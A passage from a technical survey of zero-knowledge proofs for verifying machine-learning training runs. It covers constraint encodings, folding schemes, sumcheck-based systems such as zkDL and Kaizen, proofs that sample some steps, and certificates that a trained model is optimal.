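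| Batch size or hidden neurons | Constraints, gradient descent | Constraints, perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 220 |
| 8 | 18 | 390 |
| 16 | 34 | 710 |
| 32 | 66 | 1,350 |

Gradient descent takes two constraints per example, one for the prediction and one for the gradient, plus two overall. The perceptron takes about 40 per neuron, mostly for the sign test. Proofs took less than 0.3 seconds for gradient descent and less than 0.35 for the perceptron. The smallest circuits were slower than the next size up, so these times mainly reflect how long the software takes to start. At the speed Setty measured for Groth16, 66 constraints would take about 5 milliseconds.

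The counts for gradient descent are so low because the circuit has no range checks. Farooqi and colleagues use a scale of $S=10^6$ and rescale a product with the single constraint $z\cdot S=x\cdot y$, without a remainder. This gives the right result only when $S$ divides the product exactly. Otherwise the constraint rejects the correctly rounded value and accepts only the quotient in the field, just as $30/11$ became 67 modulo 101. With proper rounding in the 32-bit format, a batch of 32 would take about 1,700 constraints instead of 66. The perceptron circuit also covers only the forward pass, leaving backpropagation for future work. The prototype shows how naturally a training step fits into R1CS, but its figures give little indication of how much computation a sound proof would need.

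### Boosted decision trees

XGBoost builds a sequence of decision trees instead of using gradients to update a fixed set of weights. Each tree corrects the errors of those before it. A tree compares an example's features with thresholds, one at a time, until the example reaches a leaf, whose weight changes the example's score. *ZKBoost* proves that this kind of training was done correctly for yes-or-no predictions.

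The first and second derivatives of the logistic loss determine the leaf weights. If the current score gives example $i$ a probability $p_i$, these derivatives are

$$g_i=p_i-y_i,\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i).$$

For a leaf whose examples have the sums $G=\sum g_i$ and $H=\sum h_i$, the weight and the new score are

$$w=\frac{G}{H+\lambda},\qquad z_i'=z_i-\eta\,w,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Dividing by the second derivative lets the step take account of the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

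The same sums determine where to split the data. For any group of examples, let $V=G^2/(H+\lambda)$. Splitting the group into a left and a right part then has the gain

$$\tfrac12\,(V_L+V_R-V)-\gamma,$$

with a constant penalty $\gamma$, and XGBoost chooses the split with the largest gain. Take four examples with $p_i=0.5$, two of them positive and two negative, and let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$. A split that separates the two classes has $G_L=-1$, $G_R=1$ and $H_L=H_R=0.5$, so its gain is 0.67. Separating one positive example from the other three gives only 0.17. The better split produces leaf weights of $-0.67$ and $0.67$, and with $\eta=0.3$ the scores move from 0 to 0.2 for the positive examples and $-0.2$ for the negative ones.

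Repeating the training inside a proof would take a lot of computation, because the constraints would have to sort the data into groups without revealing the splits. *ZKBoost* instead treats the finished trees as advice. The check first finds the leaf that each example reaches in every tree and computes the intermediate scores between trees. It then adds up the derivatives in each leaf and combines these sums up to the root. Finally, it confirms that every split has the largest possible gain, with a fixed rule for ties, and that every leaf has the right weight. Once the scores are in the witness, the trees no longer depend on one another, so the prover can work on them in parallel.

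To add up the derivatives, *ZKBoost* adapts the lookup argument. If example $j$ belongs in group $a_j$ and contributes $g_j$, the group totals $T_i$ must satisfy

$$\sum_j\frac{g_j}{X+a_j}=\sum_i\frac{T_i}{X+i}.$$

The derivatives replace the counts in an ordinary lookup. This made the step about four times as fast as an earlier method that simulates computer memory.

*ZKBoost* works modulo a prime $p = 2^n-1$ and reads the sign of a number from the top bit of its $n$ bits. Zero can then be written as either $n$ zeros or $n$ ones, since $n$ ones equal $p$. When gains are compared, a prover could use the second form to make zero look negative and pass off an inferior split as the best. An extra check that the number is not zero whenever its sign bit is 1 prevents this, and adds two values and three multiplications.

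The proof covers a modified version of XGBoost that replaces the sigmoid with a straight line between $-2$ and 2. The approximation is off by at most 0.12, but $p_i(1-p_i)$, the term used as the second derivative, is no longer the derivative of the first. Training therefore uses a rule that doesn't correspond exactly to any loss, though accuracy barely drops.

For 100 trees of depth 5, *ZKBoost* reports these times on one processor thread:

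| Dataset | Records | Features | Ordinary XGBoost | Fixed-point training | Proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.02 s | 0.74 s | 18.7 min | 52 GB |
| Credit default | 30,001 | 23 | 0.22 s | 6.83 s | 21.8 min | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 50,000 | 54 | 0.52 s | 18.47 s | 52.5 min | 154 GB |

The proof for 569 records takes almost as long as the one for 30,001, probably because most of the work is comparing splits. With 128 possible thresholds per feature, the credit dataset has 2,944 candidate splits at each node and about 9 million across all the trees, regardless of the number of records. For the two larger datasets, the proof takes about 6,000 times as long as ordinary training.

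These times are for a fast local connection. Proofs took 71 to 77 percent longer on a slower connection with a 60-millisecond delay. The proof is interactive and not succinct, so the verifier has to take part and receive all the data, and nobody else can rely on the result. In return, proving is fast. A simplified version of *ZKBoost* for random forests, which train their trees independently, took 26 minutes for 262,144 records, compared with 155 minutes for Sparrow, an earlier SNARK whose proofs anyone can verify.

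## Proving many training steps and deep networks

The most direct way to prove a whole training run is to put every step into one R1CS. Each step adds a copy of the same constraints, and the variables for its new weights are reused as the old weights in the next copy. For the linear model with 1,024 features and batches of 64, each step takes about 193,000 constraints, so 10,000 steps take about 1.9 billion.

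A Groth16 proof of all this would still be quick to check, but the prover would need a lot of memory. A field element takes 32 bytes, so a witness with one variable per constraint takes 62 GB in this example, and the vectors $Az$, $Bz$ and $Cz$ take another 62 GB each. For the 512-by-512 layer, even the encoding with the fewest constraints, 6.4 million per step, would need a 2 TB witness.

The developer also has to fix the number of steps in advance, because it determines the size of the matrices. But many developers stop training when the loss on held-out data no longer falls.

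Making a separate proof for each step avoids both problems. The public inputs of each proof include a commitment to the weights before the step and another to the weights after it. The verifier checks that each proof's starting commitment matches the previous proof's ending commitment. The prover needs memory for only one step and can stop at any time, but the verifier has to check thousands of proofs.

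### Incremental proofs

In *incrementally verifiable computation*, each new proof covers one more step and the validity of the previous proof, so the verifier checks only the last proof. *VeriSBOM* (2026), which applies the technique to inventories of software components, describes it for any function $F$ applied repeatedly.

In training, $F$ is one step. Its state $s_i$ contains the step number, the commitment to the dataset and a commitment to the current weights:

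$$s_i=F(s_{i-1},\,\omega_i).$$

The private input $\omega_i$ contains the weights themselves, the batch and all the advice. Given a proof that $s_{i-1}$ results from the first $i-1$ steps, the prover makes a proof that $s_i$ results from the first $i$ steps.

Recursion is one way to prove many training steps. The circuit for step $i$ contains the constraints for $F$ and constraints that check the previous proof using the SNARK's verifier. This works for any number of steps, but every copy of the circuit must include the verifier. For Groth16, that means computing elliptic-curve pairings with additions and multiplications in a different field from the circuit's own, which can take millions of constraints.

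*Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) leaves the verifier out. Its prover merges the constraints of each new step with those of all earlier steps, which the paper calls *folding*, and makes a single SNARK at the end instead of proving each step separately.

### Folding two instances into one

Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ satisfy the same R1CS, with matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The obvious way to merge them is to add them with a random weight $\rho$, so that $z=z_1+\rho z_2$. But multiplying out gives

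$$(Az)\circ(Bz)=Az_1\circ Bz_1+\rho\,(Az_1\circ Bz_2+Az_2\circ Bz_1)+\rho^2\,Az_2\circ Bz_2,$$

while $Cz$ is only $Cz_1+\rho\,Cz_2$. The left side has mixed products that the right side lacks, and $\rho^2$ where the right side has $\rho$. The constant entry of $z$ has also changed from $1$ to $1+\rho$.

Nova therefore uses a *relaxed R1CS*, with an additional number $u$ and an error vector $E$:

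$$(Az)\circ(Bz)=u\,(Cz)+E,\qquad z=(io,\,u,\,w).$$

The number $u$ takes the place of the constant entry. As LambdaClass' *Incrementally verifiable computation* points out, every ordinary R1CS is also a relaxed one, with $u=1$ and $E=0$. Two relaxed instances combine by the rules

$$z=z_1+\rho z_2,\qquad u=u_1+\rho u_2,\qquad E=E_1+\rho\,T+\rho^2E_2,$$

where the *cross term* $T$ collects everything that belongs to the first power of $\rho$:

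$$T=Az_1\circ Bz_2+Az_2\circ Bz_1-u_1\,Cz_2-u_2\,Cz_1.$$

Substituting these into the relaxed equation shows that both sides agree for every $\rho$.

The program from the first worked example, which cubes $a$, adds 3 and divides 30 by the result, can serve as a test. Its vector for $a=3$ was $z_1=(3,1,1,9,27)$. For $a=-1$ the cube is $-1$ and $30/2=15$, so $z_2=(-1,15,1,1,-1)$. The products are

| | $Az$ | $Bz$ | $Cz$ |
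|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $(3,9,1)$ | $(3,3,30)$ | $(9,27,30)$ |
| $z_2$ | $(-1,1,15)$ | $(-1,-1,2)$ | $(1,-1,30)$ |

and the cross term is $T=(-16,-32,392)$. With $\rho=2$, the folded vector is $z=(1,31,3,11,25)$, with $u=3$ and $E=2T=(-32,-64,784)$. The three relaxed constraints hold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
1\cdot1&=3\cdot11-32,\\
11\cdot1&=3\cdot25-64,\\
31\cdot34&=3\cdot90+784.
\end{aligned}
$$

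The folded vector does not describe a run of the program, since the cube of 1 is not 25. But it is the same length as the original vectors, and except with negligible probability, it satisfies the relaxed equation only if both of them were valid.

Suppose the prover claims $30/2=16$ in the second run. The last constraint of $z_2$ is then off by 2, which leaves an error of $2\rho^2$ in the folded constraint. The prover can try to cancel this error by adding some number $d$ to the cross term, but this works only if $2\rho^2=d\rho$, which holds for only one nonzero $\rho$. A prover who knew that $\rho$ would be 2 could choose $d=4$ and succeed. The prover must therefore commit to $T$ before learning $\rho$, and a false instance then goes undetected with probability at most $2/p$.

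### From folding to one final proof

The vectors $w$, $T$ and $E$ are as long as the witness or the constraint list of a step, so the folding has to work on short commitments to them. Nova uses commitments that can be added. In a Pedersen commitment, which Sun and colleagues also use, the commitment to a vector $w$ is a sum of fixed public group elements $G_j$, each multiplied by an entry of $w$, plus a random multiple of another element $H$ that hides the rest:

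$$[w]=\sum_j w_jG_j+kH.$$

Consequently $[w_1]+\rho\,[w_2]$ is a commitment to $w_1+\rho w_2$. A newly added step has $E_2=0$, so folding its commitments takes one hash to derive $\rho$ and two multiplications of a group element:

$$[w]=[w_1]+\rho\,[w_2],\qquad [E]=[E_1]+\rho\,[T].$$

This takes on the order of 10,000 constraints, far fewer than a pairing requires. The coordinates of a group element lie in a different field from $\rho$, so implementations alternate between two elliptic curves, where the coordinate field of each curve is the scalar field of the other.

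At step $i$ the circuit does the following:

1. It applies $F$ to the old state and the private input, and obtains the new state.
2. It folds the commitments of step $i-1$ into those of a running instance, which stands for all steps before that.
3. It outputs a hash of the new state and the new running instance, so that the next step has to continue from exactly these.

Each step's circuit folds the previous step's instance instead of its own because its own witness is not complete until the circuit has finished. After the last step, the running instance and the last step's instance remain. The prover folds them together and uses a SNARK such as Spartan to prove knowledge of vectors that satisfy the result.

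One proof of the final folded instance is enough to verify every step. If that instance has a valid vector, so do the two instances folded into it, except with negligible probability. One is the circuit of the last step. Its constraints hold, so the last step applied $F$ correctly and folded the step before it correctly. The other is the running instance at that point, which also has a valid vector, so the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

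The prover needs memory for about two instances of one step, and the final proof is the same size as a proof of a single step. But Tan and colleagues point out that proving every iteration inherently takes work proportional to the number of iterations, and Nova's prover has to compute and commit to both $w$ and $T$ at each iteration.

For a deep network, passing the weights from step to step also adds many constraints. If the state contains a Poseidon hash of the weights, the circuit has to hash the old weights, to show that they match, and then the new ones. With seven 32-bit weights packed into each field element, a network of 10 million weights takes about 174 million constraints per hash, or 347 million per step. At the rate of the 512-by-512 layer, the training itself would take about 240 million. Even that figure relies on Freivalds' check and lookups, which pose the same problem for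 Nova as for Groth16 because Nova also commits to a step's whole witness at once.

### Sumcheck for a matrix product

Most systems for deep networks no longer use plain R1CS. A layer consists of a few large operations with a regular structure, which a list of separate constraints doesn't exploit. *zkVC* (2025) uses a better encoding that rewrites the product of two $n\times n$ matrices as a product of polynomials, reducing the number of constraints from the order of $n^3$ to the order of $n$. This made proofs of matrix products about 12 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the drop in constraints suggests, presumably because the prover still has to process every matrix entry.

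Sumcheck proves the product without writing it out as constraints at all. It first extends each matrix to a polynomial. For a $2\times2$ matrix $M$ with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the *multilinear extension* is

$$\tilde M(u,k)=(1-u)(1-k)M_{00}+(1-u)k\,M_{01}+u(1-k)M_{10}+uk\,M_{11}.$$

It gives the matrix entries when $u$ and $k$ are 0 or 1, but it is also defined for all other field elements. Larger matrices need one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. If $P=MN$, then for every $u$ and $v$

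$$\tilde P(u,v)=\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\tilde M(u,k)\,\tilde N(k,v).$$

Take the matrices from the example of Freivalds' check:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad N=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks random values, say $u=2$ and $v=3$. Then $\tilde P(2,3)=100$, and the sum on the right is $5\cdot8+6\cdot10$, which is also 100. To prove the sum, the prover replaces $k$ with a variable $X$ and sends the polynomial

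$$g(X)=\tilde M(2,X)\,\tilde N(X,3)=(5+X)(8+2X)=40+18X+2X^2.$$

The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$ and picks another random value, say $X=4$, where $g(4)=144$. Finally, it confirms that $\tilde M(2,4)\cdot\tilde N(4,3)=9\cdot16=144$. These steps reduce the claim about the whole product to a claim about a single value of each factor.

If the prover had changed the 50 in $P$ to 51, $\tilde P(2,3)$ would be 106. The prover would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as $43+18X+2X^2$. At $X=4$ this gives 147, which doesn't match the product of the two factors. A false quadratic can match the true one at most at two values of $X$.

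For $n=512$ there are nine such rounds, one for each binary digit of $k$, and the prover sends 27 numbers in all. Most of the work is evaluating the three extensions, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, as in Freivalds' check. These are ordinary field multiplications, which each take a small fraction of a microsecond, whereas Spartan needed about 35 microseconds per constraint in Setty's measurements. Spartan also uses sumcheck, but applies it to the list of constraints, which has $n^3$ entries when the product is written out as constraints.

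The value $\tilde M(2,4)$ comes from the weights, so the prover opens it from the commitment to them. $N$ is often the output of another operation, in which case the claim about $\tilde N(4,3)$ can start the next sumcheck. Chaining sumchecks this way gives the Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum protocol, usually called GKR. The prover then doesn't have to commit to results between two arithmetic operations. Comparisons, exponentials and other nonlinear functions interrupt the chain, and the systems handle them with committed bits or lookup arguments.

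*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to any network of matrix operations. For $M$ operations on $n\times n$ matrices, the prover's work grows as $Mn^2$, while the proof size and verification time grow as $\log(Mn)$. A second, recursive proof compresses the first and hides the network's architecture.

R1CS is still useful at the end of the process. The prover can make a large sumcheck proof quickly and then use Groth16 to prove that a verifier would accept it. The R1CS then encodes only the sumcheck verifier, and the final proof is 128 bytes, the size of a Groth16 proof. Developers can also write R1CS in established languages such as Circom, which helps with the irregular parts of a training proof, such as Merkle paths.

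### Stacking layers and steps

Hydra, an early attempt to use GKR for training, changed the training procedure to suit the proof. As Peng and colleagues describe it, Hydra splits a network into subcircuits. It rounds the weights of the bottom layers, freezes them and retrains the rest, then repeats this for the next part. This procedure can be proved, but it differs from the one developers normally use.

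Sun and colleagues took a different route in 2023 with their system zkDL. In a network with ReLU, the prover has to commit to the bits that establish each sign, so every layer already starts and ends with committed values. The proof of one layer then doesn't depend on the proof of the next, and the same is true of training steps. zkDL uses this independence to prove them all at once. It stacks the matrices of $K$ products $Z^{(i)}=X^{(i)}Y^{(i)}$ and proves the single equation

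$$\tilde Z(w,u,v)=\sum_i\tilde\beta(w,i)\sum_k\tilde X(i,u,k)\,\tilde Y(i,k,v).$$

The factor $\tilde\beta(w,i)$ gives each product its own weight, determined by a random point $w$, so an error in one product can't reliably cancel an error in another. Stacking $K$ products adds $\log_2K$ rounds to the sumcheck. Eight equal layers over 1,024 steps make 8,192 products, which need 13 more rounds than one product.

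The update equations still enforce the order of the training steps. They connect the old weights, the gradient and the new weights of each step, all of which the prover has committed to. The proof can check these equations together, even though training had to carry out the steps one after another.

Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on a perceptron with eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million weights, which learned to classify small colour images. With batches of 64 on one A100 GPU, the average figures per step were:

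| Proof covers | Proving | Commitments | Rest of the proof | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation in turn | 49 s | 750 kB | 85 kB | 46 s |
| One step at once | 6.2 s | 270 kB | 12 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 steps at once | 0.84 s | 61 kB | 0.88 kB | 0.84 s |
| 1,024 steps at once | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.033 kB | 0.19 s |

Stacking makes proving faster because a GPU can process the stacked matrices in parallel, although the number of operations stays the same. The gain stops at 16 steps, when the data no longer fit into the GPU's memory. Proof size and verification time continue to fall because the size of the commitments grows only with the square root of the amount of data.

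Proving all 1,024 steps takes 15 minutes, and the commitments and proof total about 9 MB. Verification takes more than three minutes, which is too long for a verifier with little computing power, and this time grows with the length of the run. The prover also has to store every set of weights until the proof is done, which takes about 41 GB for 1,024 steps of this network.

The network is also convenient to prove, because its loss is the squared error, where a classifier would normally use softmax.

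### Separate proofs and later audits

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* presents ZkAudit, the first of these systems to include softmax. ZkAudit uses Halo2 and makes a separate proof for each batch. Layers that the trainer has frozen need only a forward pass.

For MobileNet v2, an image classifier designed for phones, a proof of one training step on one image is 9 kB and takes 10 milliseconds to check. For a small recommender system, proving takes 3 to 24 seconds per example, depending on precision, and each proof is 4.6 kB. Training MobileNet v2 for one pass over the paper's 15,557 skin images, with one image per step, would produce 140 MB of proofs and take 156 seconds to verify.

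Using many proofs also gives a dishonest prover more chances to cheat. For $D$ examples and $T$ steps, ZkAudit produces up to $D+4T$ hashes, commitments and proofs, and the paper concludes that their security level in bits must grow by this factor. But its argument requires only $\log_2(D+4T)$ extra bits for each part, because the error probabilities add up. For 10,000 examples and 10,000 steps, that is 16 bits.

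The training proof leaves two public commitments behind, one to the data and one to the final weights. Anyone can then propose an audit function $F(\text{data},\text{weights})$. If the trainer agrees to run it, the trainer publishes the result with a proof that it came from the same committed values. The paper tries several such audits:

| Audit | What the trainer proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where a film ranks among the recommendations, to within 5% | $0.42 |
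| Censorship, more precise | The same, to within 1% | $10.59 |
| Copyright | That no training image resembles a given work | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change after retraining with altered inputs | $8,456 |

The censorship audits take little computation because they use a random sample of 600 items for the 5% margin and 14,979 for the 1% margin. The copyright audit compares features that a network extracts from the images, so its accuracy depends on how well those features measure similarity. The counterfactual audit takes the most computation because it includes two complete proofs of training.

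Without the training proof, these audits would be much less informative, because a trainer could present a harmless dataset that wasn't used to train the model.

### Recursion with sumcheck proofs

zkDL and ZkAudit both leave the verifier with work that grows with the run. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, removed this growth with a system called Kaizen. The prover makes a GKR proof for each step of gradient descent and then combines it recursively with the proof of all earlier steps. After every step there is a commitment to the current model and a short proof of the entire run up to that point, so the developer doesn't have to decide beforehand when to stop.

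Running a GKR verifier inside another proof takes a lot of computation, mainly because of the commitments it has to open. Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that can be aggregated, so the recursive circuit has less to check. In the first version, this made Kaizen 43 times as fast as a generic recursive proof and reduced the additional memory to less than 1/200 as much.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on VGG-11, a convolutional image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16. Their first version took 22 minutes to prove each step, and its proof was 1.36 MB regardless of the number of steps. Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Verification in the later version takes 130 milliseconds.

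Kaizen takes about a thousand times as long per step as zkDL for a network with the same number of weights. Recursion accounts for only part of the difference. VGG-11 also needs far more multiplications per weight than a perceptron, because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image. Like zkDL, Kaizen uses the squared error as its loss.

Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, apply the same general plan to recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time. Such a network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, for example

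$$h_t=\tanh(W_x\,x_t+W_h\,h_{t-1}),$$

and uses the same weights at every position. To compute the gradient, backpropagation works back through all positions and adds up their contributions. The proof has to show that every position used the same committed weights and that the sum includes all of them. The derivative of tanh is $1-h_t^2$, so the backward pass can be computed from values that the forward pass has already established.

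SUMMER proves the arithmetic with sumcheck and uses the lookup argument based on logarithmic derivatives for tanh and softmax. It then uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs of the training steps. For a character-level model with 12 million weights, each step takes 70.1 seconds to prove. The final proof is 165 kB and takes 20 milliseconds to check, however long the training run was.

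In Li and Fan's comparison on the same model, SUMMER was 8.5 times as fast as a baseline built with incrementally verifiable computation and used less than a tenth of the memory. This comparison is more informative than dividing Kaizen's 882 seconds by 70, which would overstate the progress because the two networks require very different amounts of work per step.

### Language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have hundreds of times as many weights as these examples. Proofs of their answers are more advanced than proofs of their training, partly because the weights stay the same between answers. *Sable* does not count the commitment to its model's 34 billion weight elements in its proving time, because the prover computes it only once per model. Full training changes all the weights at every step, so the prover would have to commit to them again each time.

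Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this, because it freezes the original weights. *VeriLoRA* uses it to prove fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Lookups cover softmax and the activation function in both the forward and backward passes. The test updated only the attention mechanism's value projection matrices in each layer, and used a single text per step.

Proving such a step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest, on one GPU. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, but most of them are to frozen weights, so a longer run could in principle reuse those. Each step produces its own set of proofs, which are not merged, and verification takes 2 to 4 seconds per step.

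One of *VeriLoRA*'s checks is circular as the paper describes it. To prove an element-wise product $C=A\circ B$, the protocol looks up the values $C_i+\alpha A_iB_i$ in a public table. These values already contain the product $A_iB_i$, which therefore needs its own proof. The table would also have to cover every pair of field elements. This looks fixable, because sumcheck can prove element-wise products directly, as Sun and colleagues do.

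The systems compare as follows:

| System | Network | Batch | Proving per step | Proof or commitments | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Perceptron, 10 million weights | 64 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 s per step |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | 1 | 48–328 s | 9 kB per step | 10 ms per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 16 | 15 min | 1.36 MB in total | 0.13 s in total |
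| SUMMER | Recurrent, 12 million weights | – | 70 s | 165 kB in total | 20 ms in total |
| VeriLoRA | Transformers, 3–13 billion weights, mostly frozen | 1 | 122–249 s, plus commitments | 136–233 MB | 2–4 s per step |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes to add the missing recursion by proving each update that AdamW, a variant of Adam, makes to a small set of trainable weights, then merging the proofs of all steps into one. The constraints also cover rules about the data, such as quotas for particular sources, and fail if the trainer skips or reorders an update.

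None of these systems proves the pre-training of a language model, in which every weight changes over a very large number of steps. Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process would take a prohibitive amount of computation at the scale of transformers.

### Proving a sample of the steps

The prover can save most of the work by proving only some of the steps. VeriML, a system from 2021 for linear models and small networks, had the trainer commit to every intermediate state and then prove a few randomly chosen iterations. If a fraction $f$ of the steps is wrong, a sample of $k$ steps includes at least one of them with probability

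$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

With 100 samples, this is 99.997% if a tenth of the steps are wrong and 63% if one in a hundred is.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose this approach for the largest training runs. They object that existing systems prove a fixed-point approximation of training instead of the computation the GPUs performed. In their design, the trainer makes the floating-point results repeatable by forcing the GPUs to add in a fixed order, and publishes Merkle roots of intermediate results during the run. Devices on the network also record the traffic between machines.

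When an auditor later picks a step, the trainer reruns it from stored weights. A proof then shows that the recomputed values match the published roots and that randomly chosen entries follow from the previous ones under the GPU's rounding rules. The paper describes a design with 13 open problems, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

Sampling weakens soundness, because a false run can pass with more than negligible probability. A trainer could follow the promised procedure for half the run, replace all the weights with those of another model, and then continue correctly. Only one transition would be wrong, and a sample of 1,000 steps from a run of a million would have a 0.1% chance of including it. The network records might still reveal the swap.

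Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues refer to the PCP theorem, a result from complexity theory that lets a verifier check an entire proof by reading it in a few random places. The theorem depends on first rewriting the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error to many places, but a list of training checkpoints has no such redundancy.

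## Proving a property of the trained model instead of its training run

Training is a search for weights with a low loss, and checking weights is much easier than finding them. The constraints can therefore take the finished model as advice and check a condition that good weights should meet, so the number of constraints does not depend on the length of the training run. The trainer can then use floating point, GPUs and any training algorithm. Angel and colleagues describe a linear classifier that needs about 50 passes over 100,000 records to train. Their check takes a single pass, however many training needed.

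### Certificates of optimality

For some problems, an easily checked condition shows that a solution is the best possible, however the prover found it. Such a condition is a *certificate of optimality*. The best-known ones come from linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum within linear limits. To explain their compiler Otti, Angel and colleagues use the problem of maximising $3x+4y$ for non-negative $x$ and $y$ with

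$$x+2y\le14,\qquad 3x-y\ge0,\qquad x-y\le2.$$

The solution $x=6$, $y=4$ gives 34. To see that nothing better exists, multiply the first limit by $\tfrac73$ and the last by $\tfrac23$, and add them:

$$3x+4y=\tfrac73(x+2y)+\tfrac23(x-y)\le\tfrac73\cdot14+\tfrac23\cdot2=34.$$

The prover supplies both the solution and the multipliers as advice. The constraints check that the solution respects the limits, that the multipliers are valid, and that both give the same value. Encoding a solver as constraints would be far harder, because its loops have no fixed length and it reads memory at positions that depend on the data. Otti encoded a problem with 2,750 variables in 3.6 million constraints and generated the proof in less than 6 seconds. CirC, the compiler Otti is built on, could not handle more than five variables when it had to encode the solver.

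For training, Otti looks at the gradient of each example's loss separately. Its certificate is

$$\nabla\ell_i(w)=0\quad\text{for every example } i.$$

If every example's gradient is zero, so is their sum, and for a convex (bowl-shaped) loss this makes $w$ a minimum. The converse usually fails, because at most minima the examples' gradients cancel out without each being zero. Angel and colleagues therefore assume the *strong growth condition*, which says that the average squared gradient of a single example is no larger than the squared gradient of the whole loss. Under this condition, if the gradient of the whole loss is zero, every example's gradient is zero too.

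The hinge loss meets this condition if the data are *separable*, meaning that some linear model puts every example on the correct side. The certificate is then

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge1\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The paper has an equality here, $1-y_i(w\cdot x_i)=0$, which would put every example exactly on the margin. The inequality follows from the paper's description of the gradient, which is zero wherever $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge1$.

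In R1CS, each example takes one constraint per feature to compute the score, one to multiply the score by the label, and a range check to show that $y_i(w\cdot x_i)-1$ is not negative. With 168 features and the 32-bit format, that is about 230 constraints per example. As with squared error, the product needs no rescaling.

The certificate shows that the total hinge loss is zero, which is its minimum, but many models can reach that minimum. Suppose the training data are $(2,2)$ with label 1 and $(-2,-2)$ with label $-1$. The models $w=(1,0)$ and $w=(0,1)$ both have a margin of 2 on each example, so both pass. On a new example $(3,-1)$, their scores are 3 and $-1$, so they predict opposite labels. A prover who wants a particular label for that example can choose the model that predicts it.

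### Checking only some of the examples

The largest dataset in Otti's training tests, clean2, has 6,598 examples with 168 features each. Its certificate compiled to 9.4 million constraints, or about 1,400 per example, partly because Otti uses 64-bit numbers. Spartan ran out of memory on a machine with 200 GB.

Angel and colleagues then had the constraints check only half of the examples. This required 6.8 million constraints, and the proof took 18 seconds to generate and 1.3 seconds to verify, while training took about half a second. Across all datasets, training with a proof took on average about 80 times as long as training alone.

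Some of these datasets are effectively smaller than their record counts. The kddcup dataset has 494,020 records, but its certificate has only 198,840 constraints, fewer than one per record. Angel's team reduced datasets with many classes to two separable classes, which probably left only a small part of the records.

Checking a sample weakens soundness. If $\ell$ of $n$ examples violate the condition and the verifier checks $k$ at random, the chance of catching at least one is

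$$1-\binom{n-\ell}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Checking a random half of the examples has a 50% chance of catching a single bad example and a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of ten. A lender who wanted to misclassify one particular customer in the training data would therefore go undetected half the time. The sample also has to come from a source the prover doesn't control. A prover who derived it by hashing the commitment could keep making new commitments until the sample missed the bad example, which would take two attempts on average.

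Angel and colleagues argue that a model that passes such a partial check should still be close to optimal, but they leave the question of how close to future work. They also conjecture that any theorem guaranteeing fast convergence of stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches) yields this kind of probabilistic certificate. They reason that training can converge fast only if, near the optimum, the gradients of single examples cannot move the weights far away. For now the method excludes data that are not linearly separable, which rules out most practical classification problems.

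### Distance from the optimum

When the data are not separable, the constraints have to look at the whole gradient, which a real training run never brings to exactly zero. Tan and colleagues therefore prove that the model is close to the best one. If $w^*$ minimises the loss, a model $w$ is *$\epsilon$-vicinal* when

$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert\le\epsilon.$$

Nobody has to know $w^*$ to check this. Suppose the loss is $L(w)=C(w)+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $C$ is convex and smooth and the second term is the usual L2 penalty. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a line, so

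$$\bigl(\nabla C(w)-\nabla C(w^*)\bigr)\cdot(w-w^*)\ge0.$$

The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$, which adds $\lambda\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ to this product. Since $\nabla L(w^*)=0$, the two parts together give

$$\nabla L(w)\cdot(w-w^*)\ge\lambda\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2.$$

The left side is at most $\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert$. Dividing by the distance leaves

$$\lVert w-w^*\rVert\le\frac{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}{\lambda}.$$

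For the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac14w^2$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the gradient is $1.5w-1$, so the optimum is $w=\tfrac23$. A model that stopped at $w=0.66$ has a gradient of $-0.01$, which bounds its distance from the optimum by $0.01/0.5=0.02$. This is three times the true distance, 0.0067, because the bound uses only the penalty's curvature, 0.5, while the whole loss has a curvature of 1.5. For logistic regression, the full curvature depends on the unknown optimum, so the prover cannot use it.

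The constraints compute the gradient in one pass over the committed data and then check that

$$\sum_j g_j^2\le(\lambda\epsilon)^2,$$

which avoids the square root. The penalty also removes the choice that Otti's certificate leaves open. With a moderate penalty, the two-example dataset has a single best model, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$, and neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ is anywhere near it.

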